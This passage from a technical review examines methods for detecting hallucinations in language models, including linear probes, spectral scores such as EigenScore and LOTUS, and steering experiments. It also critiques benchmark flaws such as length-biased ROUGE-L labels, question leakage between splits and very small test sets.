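Distance to the averages has an advantage over simpler methods only on TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers are popular misconceptions. One simpler method asks the model whether an answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "true". With Qwen2-7B, this method had an AUROC of 0.48 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.93 for distance to the averages. On three other question sets, it scored 0.93 to 0.95, and distance to the averages scored 0.91 to 0.97.

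### Changing the hidden states

A probe can find a direction that correlates with errors but does not contribute to them. Cho and colleagues therefore intervened on the hidden states in three ways, and they distinguish the conclusions that each intervention supports.

**Steering** adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden states while the model writes. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate on 617 held-out questions was 56% without steering. It rose to 61% with the strongest steering towards incorrect answers and fell to 52% with the strongest steering in the opposite direction. Steering with a random direction changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. Results were broadly similar in five other models. Steering shows that a direction can influence what the model writes, but not how many other directions could do the same.

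Lee and colleagues obtained a similar effect with the mean shift in Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions varied by 5.8 percentage points over the range they tried. Their description has a sign error somewhere. They define δ as pointing towards hallucination but report that adding more of it makes the model more truthful.

**Erasure** removes the direction and tests whether a classifier can still recover the label. In the five models that Cho and colleagues tested, the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. They call this evidence that the subspace is necessary for detection, but also point out that removing one direction is enough in theory to prevent any linear classifier from telling two groups apart. The 0.499 in Lee and colleagues' table is the same kind of result. Erasure would produce this result whether the model used one direction or eight.

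**Distributed alignment search** tests the number of directions. Researchers take the hidden states of a correct and an incorrect answer, rotate the coordinate system, and swap the first k coordinates between them. They train the rotation so that the swap reverses the predicted correctness of the two answers, and repeat the search for different values of k.

| Model | Best k | AUROC at best k | AUROC at k = 32 |
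|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2-Large | 1 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 0.927 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3 | 0.916 | 0.894 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the causal effect occupies at most five dimensions in these models. They showed only that swapping five or fewer coordinates is enough to produce the effect at the one layer they examined, so the model could also carry the same information in other directions. The swap reverses a prediction about correctness, which isn't the same as changing the answer the model writes.

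### A direction for each dataset

If these few directions represented truth in general, a probe trained on one question set should work on another. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on science questions (SciQ), commonsense questions (CSQA) and claims to verify (FEVER), where average AUROCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. They then trained probes on several datasets and tested them on one that was left out. The table shows six of the eight models.

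| Model | Within TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA to other sets | Joint training to a new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |

Joint training raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models, all of which have at least a billion parameters. It barely helped the three GPT-2 models, which are smaller and not instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning.

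The probes failed because the direction changed between datasets, although each dataset had a usable one. On HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, while a probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.08. A score of 0.18 is more troubling than 0.5 because the probe consistently rated hallucinated answers above correct ones. It must have learned some property that accompanies correct answers in TruthfulQA and incorrect ones in HaluEval.

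Lee and colleagues found nearly the same geometry. Mean shifts from different datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.12, compared with 0.85 for two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the two halves of TruthfulQA also share their format and the way people wrote the answers. With 500 labelled examples from a new dataset, a probe for Mistral-7B averaged an AUROC of only 0.70, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on the full dataset. The evidence for joint training is stronger because it produced directions that worked on data the probe had not seen. Other researchers have also reported failures to transfer.

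### One direction for unsupported statements

Some probes test for claims that a supplied text does not support. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, gave a second model, the observer, a document followed by a continuation. They trained a linear probe on the observer's hidden state at the final full stop. The method needs no access to the model that wrote the text, so it can check the output of a commercial system.

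The probe's F1 score combines the share of flagged texts that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated texts that it flags, and has a maximum of 1. On two sets of news summaries, the probe scored 0.97 and 0.99. ContraTales is a set of short stories whose last sentence may contradict the first. For example, a story might begin with a bald man and end with him going for a haircut. On this set, the probe scored 0.75, while a measure of word overlap scored 0.66.

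Any linear probe yields a single direction because its weights form one vector, so the title's claim needs evidence that the same direction works on other data. O'Neill and colleagues found that probes trained on one of two news datasets lost little accuracy on the other. But a GPT-4.1 model wrote the hallucinated sentences for both datasets, following the same instruction to add a made-up detail, so the probes could have learned to recognise that model's inventions. The researchers acknowledge that such artefacts may inflate their results.

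Their steering experiment suggests that the direction may partly represent whether text repeats what came before, which would help to detect invented details without representing truth. In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest push towards hallucination produced unsupported claims in 86% of summaries and repetition in less than 5%. The strongest push away from hallucination reduced unsupported claims to 35% but made 84% of summaries repetitive. When the researchers ran the probe on a million passages of unrelated text, the lowest-scoring passages were full of repeated phrases.

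### HaloScope, HARP and LOTUS

Researchers have also built detectors that reduce hidden states to a small subspace before classifying them. HaloScope (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) uses the model's own answers without labels. According to *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026), it applies singular value decomposition to unlabelled hidden states and looks for the hallucination signal in the leading directions. Cho and colleagues point out that the relevant direction changes between datasets and is hard to identify without labels.

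HARP, by Hu and colleagues, takes its subspace from the matrix that converts a final hidden state into logits. It keeps the 256 directions with the smallest singular values, which have the least effect on the next token. A method based on large singular values would discard these directions. A small neural network, trained on labelled answers, then scores each token, and the answer's score is the highest of these.

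Sharma and colleagues' own method, LOTUS, learns its subspace from unlabelled hidden states and uses labels only for the final classifier. It works in four steps:

1. For nine consecutive middle layers and every entry of the hidden state, take the largest value over the answer's tokens. Also take the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the same percentiles of the change from each layer to the next.
2. Clip and rescale these values, so that a few extremely large activations do not dominate.
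3. Compress each of the three resulting tables with a Tucker-2 decomposition.
4. Classify the compressed numbers with a random forest, a collection of decision trees.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the table X of largest values has 9 rows for the layers and 3,584 columns for the entries. The Tucker-2 decomposition finds 5 patterns across layers, U_L, and 64 patterns across entries, U_F, that together retain as much of the energy as possible. The compressed table is

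G = U_Lᵀ X U_F,

which has 5 × 64 = 320 numbers. The three tables together give 896 numbers per answer. Treating layers and entries separately keeps the projection small, at 1.15 million coefficients, compared with 45.6 million for an ordinary principal component analysis with the same output.

Sharma and colleagues tested LOTUS on freely generated answers, ten for each question from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and TyDiQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four datasets. The ACT-ViT detector is a small transformer trained on hidden states from many layers and tokens.

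| Detector | Uses hallucination labels | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | No | 0.632 | 0.596 |
| HaloScope | No | 0.663 | 0.635 |
| HARP | Yes | 0.785 | 0.794 |
| ACT-ViT | Yes | 0.850 | 0.848 |
| LOTUS | Yes | 0.867 | 0.854 |

These tests kept all ten answers to each question together, in either the training set or the test set. HARP's published code splits the answers at random, so about 94% of questions appear in both sets. A detector can then learn which questions the model gets wrong. Random splitting raised HARP's AUROC by 0.04 to 0.13 and LOTUS's by 0.02 to 0.12.

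Even with a proper split, a detector scores higher if it recognises hard questions. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested detectors by comparing only answers to the same question. LOTUS still scored between 0.81 and 0.88 on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA, so it distinguishes correct from incorrect answers. HARP fell from 0.78 to 0.68 on TruthfulQA with Qwen.

The decomposition makes LOTUS compact but contributes little to its accuracy. Ordinary principal component analysis gave AUROCs within 0.01 of those from LOTUS when all the training data was available. Using 8 patterns across entries instead of 64 lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02. A random projection to 896 numbers, which ignores the spectrum, lowered it by between 0.02 and 0.05 but still reached 0.77 to 0.85. High-variance directions are therefore better than random ones for this task, but most of the performance does not depend on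 choosing them.

### Higher effective rank in hallucinated answers

Sharma and colleagues also compared the spectra of correct and hallucinated answers, and here found the difference in spread that spectral detectors assume. They represented each of Qwen's answers to TyDiQA by the largest value of every hidden-state entry over the answer's tokens, and formed a dataset matrix for each group. They first drew equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers. In a stricter comparison, they drew one of each from every question that had both. The table gives effective ranks computed from covariance eigenvalues.

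| Comparison and layer | Correct | Hallucinated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, embedding layer | 47.3 | 136.6 | 2.9 |
| Equal numbers, layers used by LOTUS | 97.7 | 204.7 | 2.1 |
| Same questions, embedding layer | 35.0 | 66.5 | 1.9 |
| Same questions, layers used by LOTUS | 59.6 | 93.4 | 1.6 |

Hallucinated answers had a higher effective rank at every layer, even with the questions held fixed. This appears to contradict Lee and colleagues, who report nearly identical spectra for the two groups.

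The contradiction largely disappears on closer inspection, first because a shift in means and a difference in spread can exist together.

Lee and colleagues' evidence for identical spectra is also weaker than it appears. They found correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between the 20 largest eigenvalues of the two groups on TruthfulQA, but any two steeply falling lists of numbers correlate strongly. If one group's eigenvalues fell as 1/n and the other's as 1/n^1.5, the first 20 would have a correlation of 0.99, although their effective ranks would be 12.5 and 7.1. The ratio of these ranks, about 1.8, is within the range that Sharma and colleagues found. The neural network did not improve on logistic regression, which is better evidence that spread adds little in the paired-answer design.

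The two studies also use different designs. Lee and colleagues used paired answers, while Sharma and colleagues used free generation, where a model's guesses may vary more in wording and content than its correct answers. Lee and colleagues found some evidence that the geometry changes between designs. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they labelled 817 generated answers to TruthfulQA and scored them with the mean shift computed from paired answers. The AUROC was 0.477, and the paired and generated mean shifts had a cosine similarity of −0.095. The mean shift that works well on supplied answers therefore failed to detect the model's own errors on the same question set.

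The ratio between the groups is largest at the embedding layer, where a token's vector depends only on which token it is, not on its context. Hallucinated answers must therefore have used a wider variety of words, and the later layers reduced the difference. Longer answers could also raise the effective rank, because the largest value over many tokens tends to be higher than over a few, and neither comparison holds length fixed. A higher effective rank at a middle layer therefore does not prove that the model internally registers an error.

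The words of the answer also carry a large part of the hallucination signal. A classifier that used only the embeddings of the answer's tokens reached an AUROC of 0.823 on TruthfulQA and 0.765 on TyDiQA. With the same kind of summary, the best middle layers did better, reaching about 0.875 and 0.882.

It is unclear whether the difference in spread helps classify individual answers. When Sharma and colleagues replaced LOTUS's random forest with logistic regression, which is linear, the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10 on the three smaller question sets. The random forest may have been using spread. But overfitting by the linear classifier is the more likely explanation, because it slightly outperformed the random forest on TriviaQA, which has by far the most training data, and often improved on the smaller sets when it had fewer features.

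These effective ranks also cannot serve as a detector on their own. They describe a group of answers that researchers have already sorted by label, whereas D-Score and similar methods compute a rank from the tokens of one answer. The result from Sharma and colleagues covers one model and one dataset. It supports the idea that hallucinated answers vary more as a group, which detectors based on sampled answers already use.

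### Differences between paired image captions

Vision-language models, which write text about images, offer a more direct way to examine the geometry of hallucination. Ali, Zoabi and Wolf (2025), in *Suppressing VLM Hallucinations with Spectral Representation Filtering*, took two captions for each image, one truthful and one that mentioned things not in the picture. They averaged the hidden states over each caption's tokens and subtracted the truthful average from the hallucinated one. This gives a difference vector dᵢ for each image, from which they formed the matrix

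H = (1/N) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ.

Subtraction removes much of what the two captions have in common, including the content of the image. In all three models Ali and colleagues examined, H had a few dominant eigenvalues followed by a long tail. They conclude that hallucinations occupy a low-dimensional subspace.

However, H is computed from difference vectors that were not centred, so a mean shift also contributes to it. Suppose the differences have variance 1 in every direction and a mean of length 5. The largest eigenvalue of H is then 26 and all the others are 1, even though the only structure is a constant shift. A single shift may account for the first dominant eigenvalue, but it cannot explain several.

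In a follow-up, *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the mean more directly. In MiniGPT-4, 23% of captions mentioned an object that was not in the image. Subtracting the average difference from the outputs of the feed-forward layers reduced the share only to 22%. A filter based on the whole matrix H reduced it to 13%, while shrinking all directions equally raised it to 24%. Ali and colleagues infer that hallucination is not mainly a constant offset.

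This does not refute the mean-shift result from text. A detector can use a difference between two averages even if subtracting that difference fails to correct the model, just as a thermometer can reveal a fever without curing it. The two corrections also differ greatly in strength. The filter multiplies each direction by

(τ² / (τ² + λ))^α,

where λ is the eigenvalue of H along that direction, τ² is the variance of truthful captions along it, and α was 10 for MiniGPT-4. A direction in which the two are equal keeps only about a thousandth of its size. The filter thus comes close to deleting many directions, while the other correction adds a constant.

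Text-only models lack a comparable spectrum, but the researchers also applied their filter to text. With Gemma3-4B, a filter learned from image captions raised accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions from 24.8% to 30.1%. With Dream-7B, a text model that refines a whole response in several steps, filtering reduced the rate of unfaithful replies on FaithDial from 86% to 75%. These results show that the filter can help with text, but they don't show how many directions separate true from false answers.

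TruthfulQA supplies correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, so researchers could use it for a direct test. For each question, they could subtract the correct answer's hidden state from the incorrect answer's, then compute the spectrum of these differences with and without centring. If centring removed one dominant eigenvalue and left no others, the mean shift would be the only strong direction that the errors share. Each dataset would need to be tested separately, because mean shifts from different datasets are nearly perpendicular. Combining three datasets could therefore produce three large eigenvalues even if each dataset had only one.

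## Controlled comparisons of spectral scores with simpler detectors

Researchers who propose a detector usually choose the models, questions and labelling rule used to test it. Several later studies compared spectral scores with simpler detectors on the same answers and labels. When a language model judged correctness, EigenScore, which measures the spread of sampled answers, detected hallucinations about as well as the average length of those answers. In a broader benchmark, EigenScore did worse than both perplexity and trained probes.

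### Labels that penalise long answers

Many tests of spectral scores label answers by ROUGE-L, which depends heavily on length. If the reference is a single word and an answer of n words contains it, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2 / (n + 1).

A correct answer counts as a hallucination if it has four or more words at a threshold of 0.5, or six or more at a threshold of 0.3.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of errors in both directions. One question asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with the reference answer "1813". The model named the author and the correct year in a twelve-word sentence, which scores only 0.15. Another question asks how many episodes a television season had. The answer "23 episodes" is wrong, but it scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and so passes the lower threshold.

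To measure the effect on detectors, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answer questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD, without the passages that normally accompany SQuAD. They labelled every answer twice, once by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once by asking GPT-4o-mini whether the answer matched the reference in meaning.

The two rules' results differed most when a model wrote long answers. On Natural Questions, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% by ROUGE-L and 39.0% by the judge. Adding five examples of short answers to the prompt narrowed the gap, with accuracies of 20.9% and 35.8%. Llama followed the examples more closely, and its two accuracies were then almost equal, at 28.1% and 29.2%.

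Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.72 with the judge and 0.14 with ROUGE-L. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so these figures exaggerate the usual difference in reliability.

The table shows how the average AUROC over the three question sets changed when the judge's labels replaced those from ROUGE-L. Here, effective rank and the hidden score each describe a single answer.

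| Score | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 | 0.783 → 0.784 | 0.777 → 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 | 0.742 → 0.773 | 0.750 → 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 | 0.761 → 0.746 | 0.760 → 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 → 0.638 | 0.765 → 0.611 | 0.707 → 0.678 | 0.830 → 0.697 |
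| Hidden score | 0.545 → 0.520 | 0.678 → 0.544 | 0.659 → 0.648 | 0.679 → 0.641 |
| Length of one answer | 0.790 → 0.643 | 0.908 → 0.644 | 0.692 → 0.671 | 0.865 → 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.780 → 0.680 | 0.864 → 0.645 | 0.731 → 0.721 | 0.821 → 0.713 |

All three spectral scores did worse with the judge's labels in every column. EigenScore's largest drop on a single question set was from 0.873 to 0.669, for Mistral on Natural Questions without examples. The paper reports this drop as 30.4% because it divides by the new value. Relative to the old value, it is 23%.

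The length of a single answer explains much of the change. With ROUGE-L labels, length used as a detector beat every other detector in the table, except when Llama's prompt included examples of short answers. A detector that responds to length will therefore score well under these labels even if it carries no information about truth. Repeating an answer's sentences showed the same weakness. After four repetitions, one detector's AUROC for Mistral on Natural Questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964, although the answers contained no new facts.

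### What EigenScore adds to length

Length still helps identify wrong answers when the judge supplies the labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy.

A likely reason is that longer answers give a model more room to vary its wording, and each new wording adds a direction to the sample matrix. If each word had a 90% chance of being the same in two samples, two-word answers would match 81% of the time and 20-word answers 12% of the time. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which removes part of this effect.

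With the judge's labels, the average AUROCs of EigenScore and average length differed by at most 0.025, and EigenScore's was lower for Mistral with examples. Semantic entropy beat average length in all four columns, by 0.019 to 0.080. EigenScore could still add some information to length, since their correlation is 0.83 rather than 1, but the researchers did not test the two in combination.

Some of the answers that length flags as hallucinations may also be refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination, and Llama declined to answer 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions when its prompt contained examples. A sentence explaining that the model lacks information is longer than a short factual answer, so length can identify refusals without identifying any false statements.

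Hallucinated answers probably had a higher effective rank, because they tended to be longer and effective rank correlated with length at 0.76 and 0.80. The researchers had expected a lower effective rank, on the theory that the model was ignoring part of its input. None of the published AUROCs is below 0.5, so they do not show whether effective rank was higher or lower for hallucinated answers.

Response length affects different correctness labels differently. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compares 46 estimators on four tasks, including LongWiki, which requires long factual responses. The LongWiki quality score combines precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, with recall, the number of supported claims relative to a quota of 32. A response with 10 claims, all correct, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 10/32. Its score of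 0.48 is below the study's threshold of 0.5, so it counts as an error. A response with 32 claims, 20 of them correct, scores 0.63 and passes. This rule penalises short responses, whereas ROUGE-L penalises long ones, so a detector that relies on length could succeed under one rule and fail under the other.

The study tests Mistral-7B and two Llama-2 models on tasks that include short questions, responses based on supplied documents, and questions about things that do not exist. The association between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. Although several poor estimators stayed near the bottom, the ranking changed substantially between tasks and models, so a detector's rank on one question set is weak evidence about its rank on another.

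### EigenScore on seventeen datasets

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four main models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen. Each model wrote its own responses, and all the detectors scored the same responses. GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses by comparing them with reference answers, and the researchers excluded refusals.

The table gives AUROCs by task, averaged over the four models. The probe is SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on hidden states from 60% of each dataset.

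| Task | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | EigenScore | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, eight sets | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Responses based on documents | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics, two sets | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Writing code, two sets | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
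| Using software tools | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Across all 17 datasets, EigenScore averaged 0.62, compared with 0.68 for perplexity and 0.75 for the probe. Lexical similarity, which only compares the wording of the sampled answers, averaged 0.65. EigenScore was close to chance on summaries and on the two sets of multiple-choice questions in English, where it averaged 0.55 and 0.51. It did best on mathematics and code, where models write long solutions.

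The comparison is not entirely fair to EigenScore, because the benchmark uses a variant of the original method. Li, Fang and colleagues averaged the last layer's hidden states over the tokens of each answer and sampled five answers at temperature 1.0. The original method uses the last token's hidden state at the middle layer and samples ten answers at temperature 0.5. Wang and colleagues found in their experiments that the choice of layer made little difference to effective rank, but the combined effect of these changes on EigenScore is unknown.

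Semantic entropy also did poorly on mathematics, scoring 0.56, probably because the benchmark compares whole solutions. Two solutions that reach the same number by different steps may not entail each other, so the method can count them as having different meanings. Liu and colleagues avoided this in their noise experiments by comparing only the final numbers.

Perplexity needs neither extra samples nor hidden states, yet it beat EigenScore on five of the eight tasks. In a smaller test with Llama-3.3-70B, perplexity led on all seven datasets, averaging 0.72 to EigenScore's 0.63. With Llama-3.2-3B, scoring 100 examples took 4.5 seconds with perplexity and 434 seconds with EigenScore. Almost all of EigenScore's time was spent generating the additional answers.

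The probe's advantage depends on having enough labels. For the timing test, Li, Fang and colleagues used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, with about 60 for training and 20 for testing. The probe's average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.73 for EigenScore and 0.77 for perplexity. These numbers are rough because the test sets were so small, but they agree with the general rule that detectors that need no training are most useful when labels are scarce.

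### Why sampled answers cannot judge a supplied one

Some studies report that EigenScore performs at chance, but their design almost guarantees this result. EigenScore depends only on the question, because it is computed from answers sampled independently of the answer under test. If a dataset supplies one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, both answers get the same EigenScore. The correct and incorrect groups then have identical scores, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5, even if EigenScore measures the model's uncertainty perfectly.

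*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) used this design with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were quantised, with each weight stored in only 4 bits, to fit on a small graphics card. The AUROCs below are for the best layer of a linear probe, EigenScore with ten samples, and the better of two measures of agreement between five samples. Each range covers the three models.

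| Dataset | Linear probe | EigenScore | Agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.433–0.525 | 0.502–0.541 |
| HaluEval | 0.997–0.998 | 0.439–0.529 | 0.467–0.522 |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.497–0.527 | 0.500–0.502 |
| Simple facts | 0.998–1.00 | 0.489–0.528 | 0.502 |

EigenScore's twelve results average 0.500, as the argument implies, and vary around that value because sampling is random. Aiersilan attributes the result to the design and expects sampling methods to do better when the model generates the answer itself. The design doesn't cause this problem for the probe, which uses the hidden state produced when the model processes the supplied answer.

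The probe's near-perfect scores may be inflated. The set of simple facts has 200 true statements drawn from only 78 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols. A random split almost certainly puts some of the same facts in both the training and test data, so the probe could have memorised them. Aiersilan also chose the best layer after seeing the test results, although using a fixed layer would have lowered the scores by at most 0.02.

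### A surface cue in the first layer

On HaluEval, a much simpler signal performed nearly as well as the probe. For each supplied answer, Aiersilan computed the entropy of the last token's attention weights in the first layer, averaged over the attention heads. This entropy is high when the attention is spread over many tokens. It requires no training and reached AUROCs of 0.941 for Llama, 0.902 for Mistral and 0.866 for Qwen.

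HaluEval places a relevant passage before each question. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the first attention layer operates on token embeddings, so its weights depend only on the tokens in the text and their positions. The layer can respond to a word that appears in both the passage and the answer, or to the answer's length and final token, but it can hardly respond to whether a claim follows from the passage.

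A score above 0.9 at this stage therefore suggests that HaluEval's correct and hallucinated answers differ in surface features. *The Illusion of Progress* also found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer. A probe in the middle layers can use the same cues, so its AUROC of 0.998 does not measure how well it detects falsehood. Attention entropy was much weaker on the datasets without a supporting passage, where the best of three layers scored between 0.489 and 0.774.

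Surface cues do not explain every good result from supplied answers. Lee and colleagues found that length alone barely separated correct from hallucinated answers on their own question sets. The effect of surface cues therefore needs to be checked separately for each dataset.

*PARALLAX*, which compares 22 detection methods on six datasets, focuses on such checks. Its control, which compares only the wording of the hallucinated and reference answers, scored 0.98 on HaluEval. This figure is hard to interpret because the published formula gives one number for each pair of answers, so it cannot rank one above the other, and it uses the reference answer, which a detector would not have. A probe trained on changes between layers provides better evidence. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval with supplied answers and 0.62 with freely generated ones.

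Prompt format also seems to affect scores a great deal. In *PARALLAX*, a linear probe on the last token's hidden state scored 0.54 on HaluEval, while Aiersilan's probe scored 0.998. The two studies used different models, but *PARALLAX* also reports that its prompts contained both the correct and the hallucinated answer. The last token comes after both answers, so it may be hard to tell from its hidden state which one the label refers to.

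### Whose answers are in the dataset?

*PARALLAX* tested EigenScore on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B and reports AUROCs of 0.59 on TruthfulQA, 0.55 on legal questions and 0.50 on the other four. All the datasets except RAGTruth and HaluBench supply their answers, so scores near chance on them are unsurprising. The study treats RAGTruth and HaluBench as tests of free generation, and EigenScore scored 0.50 on both.

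However, Llama-3.3-70B did not write the responses in RAGTruth. People annotated responses from six earlier models, and those labels would not apply to new responses. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* avoids this problem by testing only models that contributed responses to the dataset. HaluBench has exactly 250 correct and 250 hallucinated answers, which also suggests a fixed set of answers.

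In both cases, EigenScore apparently measured how much Llama's own answers varied, while the labels were for answers Llama had not generated. Such a score can still beat chance if the same questions are hard for every model. But a result of 0.50 is weak evidence of how well EigenScore detects a model's own errors.

Trained probes did much better on HaluBench. A probe on one layer and a probe on changes between layers both scored 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 over twelve models. They scored 0.46 and 0.47 on RAGTruth, where *PARALLAX* states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

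Its own table contradicts this. One method samples ten answers, computes the variance of each hidden-state entry across them, and trains a probe on these variances. In the table, it scores 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.82 on HaluBench. If these numbers are right, the spread of sampled answers did carry information about the labels, but using it required a classifier that could learn which entries mattered. EigenScore, which reduces the spread to a single number without training, did not capture that information. Because the text and table contradict each other, this result is too uncertain to rely on.

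### What hidden states add to the text

A detector that scores well alone may be of little use if the answer's text or token probabilities provide the same information. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to a strong baseline that does not use them. They tested trained probes rather than spectral scores.

The baseline combines five kinds of information:

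- the answer itself, such as the letter the model chose;
- surface features, such as length and format;
- the words of the response;
- token probabilities and agreement between sampled answers;
- the words of the prompt.

A logistic regression turns each kind into a score, and a second logistic regression combines the scores. The researchers then add a score from a probe on hidden states and record the change in AUROC. They keep all answers to the same prompt together, in either the training or the test data.

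Both tasks concern computer security. In the first, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B reads the description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its catalogue number. An answer counts as an error if it contains a catalogue number that does not exist. The second task consists of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the AUROCs. The baseline includes the full response for both tasks.

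| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Hidden states performed best on catalogue numbers, but this was also where they improved least on the baseline. The baseline was already close to perfect because a non-existent number can be recognized from the text. For Qwen, a classifier given only the number reached 0.983.

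The gains look more alike as a share of the baseline's mistakes. In all four rows, using hidden states reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs by between 14% and 17%. Hidden states therefore contain some information that the output lacks, even though the absolute gain on catalogue numbers is tiny.

The gain depends heavily on how strong the baseline is. Llama's gain on multiple choice was 0.060 when the baseline included only the chosen option's text, and 0.039 when it included the full response, in which Llama usually explained its choice. Li, Ma and Wang found that removing token probabilities and agreement between samples also raised the apparent gain but made the combined detector worse.

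Researchers could test spectral scores the same way, by training a baseline on answer length, perplexity and the number of distinct sampled answers, then adding EigenScore or D-Score and checking whether the AUROC rises. EigenScore's AUROC alone cannot show whether the score improves on this baseline, because EigenScore closely tracks answer length.

### Small test sets

Several comparisons rest on very few answers, and readers can sometimes infer how few from the published scores. In *OpenHalDet*, every AUROC for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, is a multiple of 1/128. Since a tie counts as half a pairing, this implies only 64 pairings of a hallucinated answer with a correct one, so the smaller group had at most eight answers. On such a test, the AUROC of a random score would have a standard deviation of at least 0.15.

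The same reasoning applies to SVAMP, one of the two mathematics sets. The AUROCs for Qwen3-8B are consistent with 402 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, so the smaller group had at most six answers. EigenScore beat perplexity in mathematics only because of SVAMP. On GSM8K, the other set, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.72 and EigenScore 0.69.

All 68 of EigenScore's AUROCs for the four main models are above 0.50, and the lowest is 0.5006. With tests this small, a detector that performs near chance should sometimes have an AUROC below 0.50. The researchers may have chosen the direction of each score after seeing the results, which would make weak detectors look slightly better than they are.

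Small samples can also make a spectral difference appear where none exists. In one experiment with GPT-2, a spectral difference between types of prompt disappeared when the number of prompts per type rose from 15 to 30. A real difference should become clearer with more data. With 15 examples of each type, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard deviation of 0.11, so the highest AUROC among twelve independent layers would average about 0.67. With 30 examples of each type, that average falls to 0.62.

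## Tests on new datasets and on confident errors

A deployed detector has to handle text unlike its training data and errors that the model makes with full confidence. Most published tests include few cases of either kind. Cho and colleagues' probes did well on TruthfulQA but poorly on other question sets.

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes on three tasks in which a model writes from a supplied source. The probes detected hallucinations reliably on the task they were trained on but did poorly on the others. Probes trained on errors that people had edited into a text also did poorly on errors that a model had made. Within a task, the probes reached 95% of their best performance by layer 4, which suggests that they relied partly on simple features of the text.

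### A shortcut in RAGTruth

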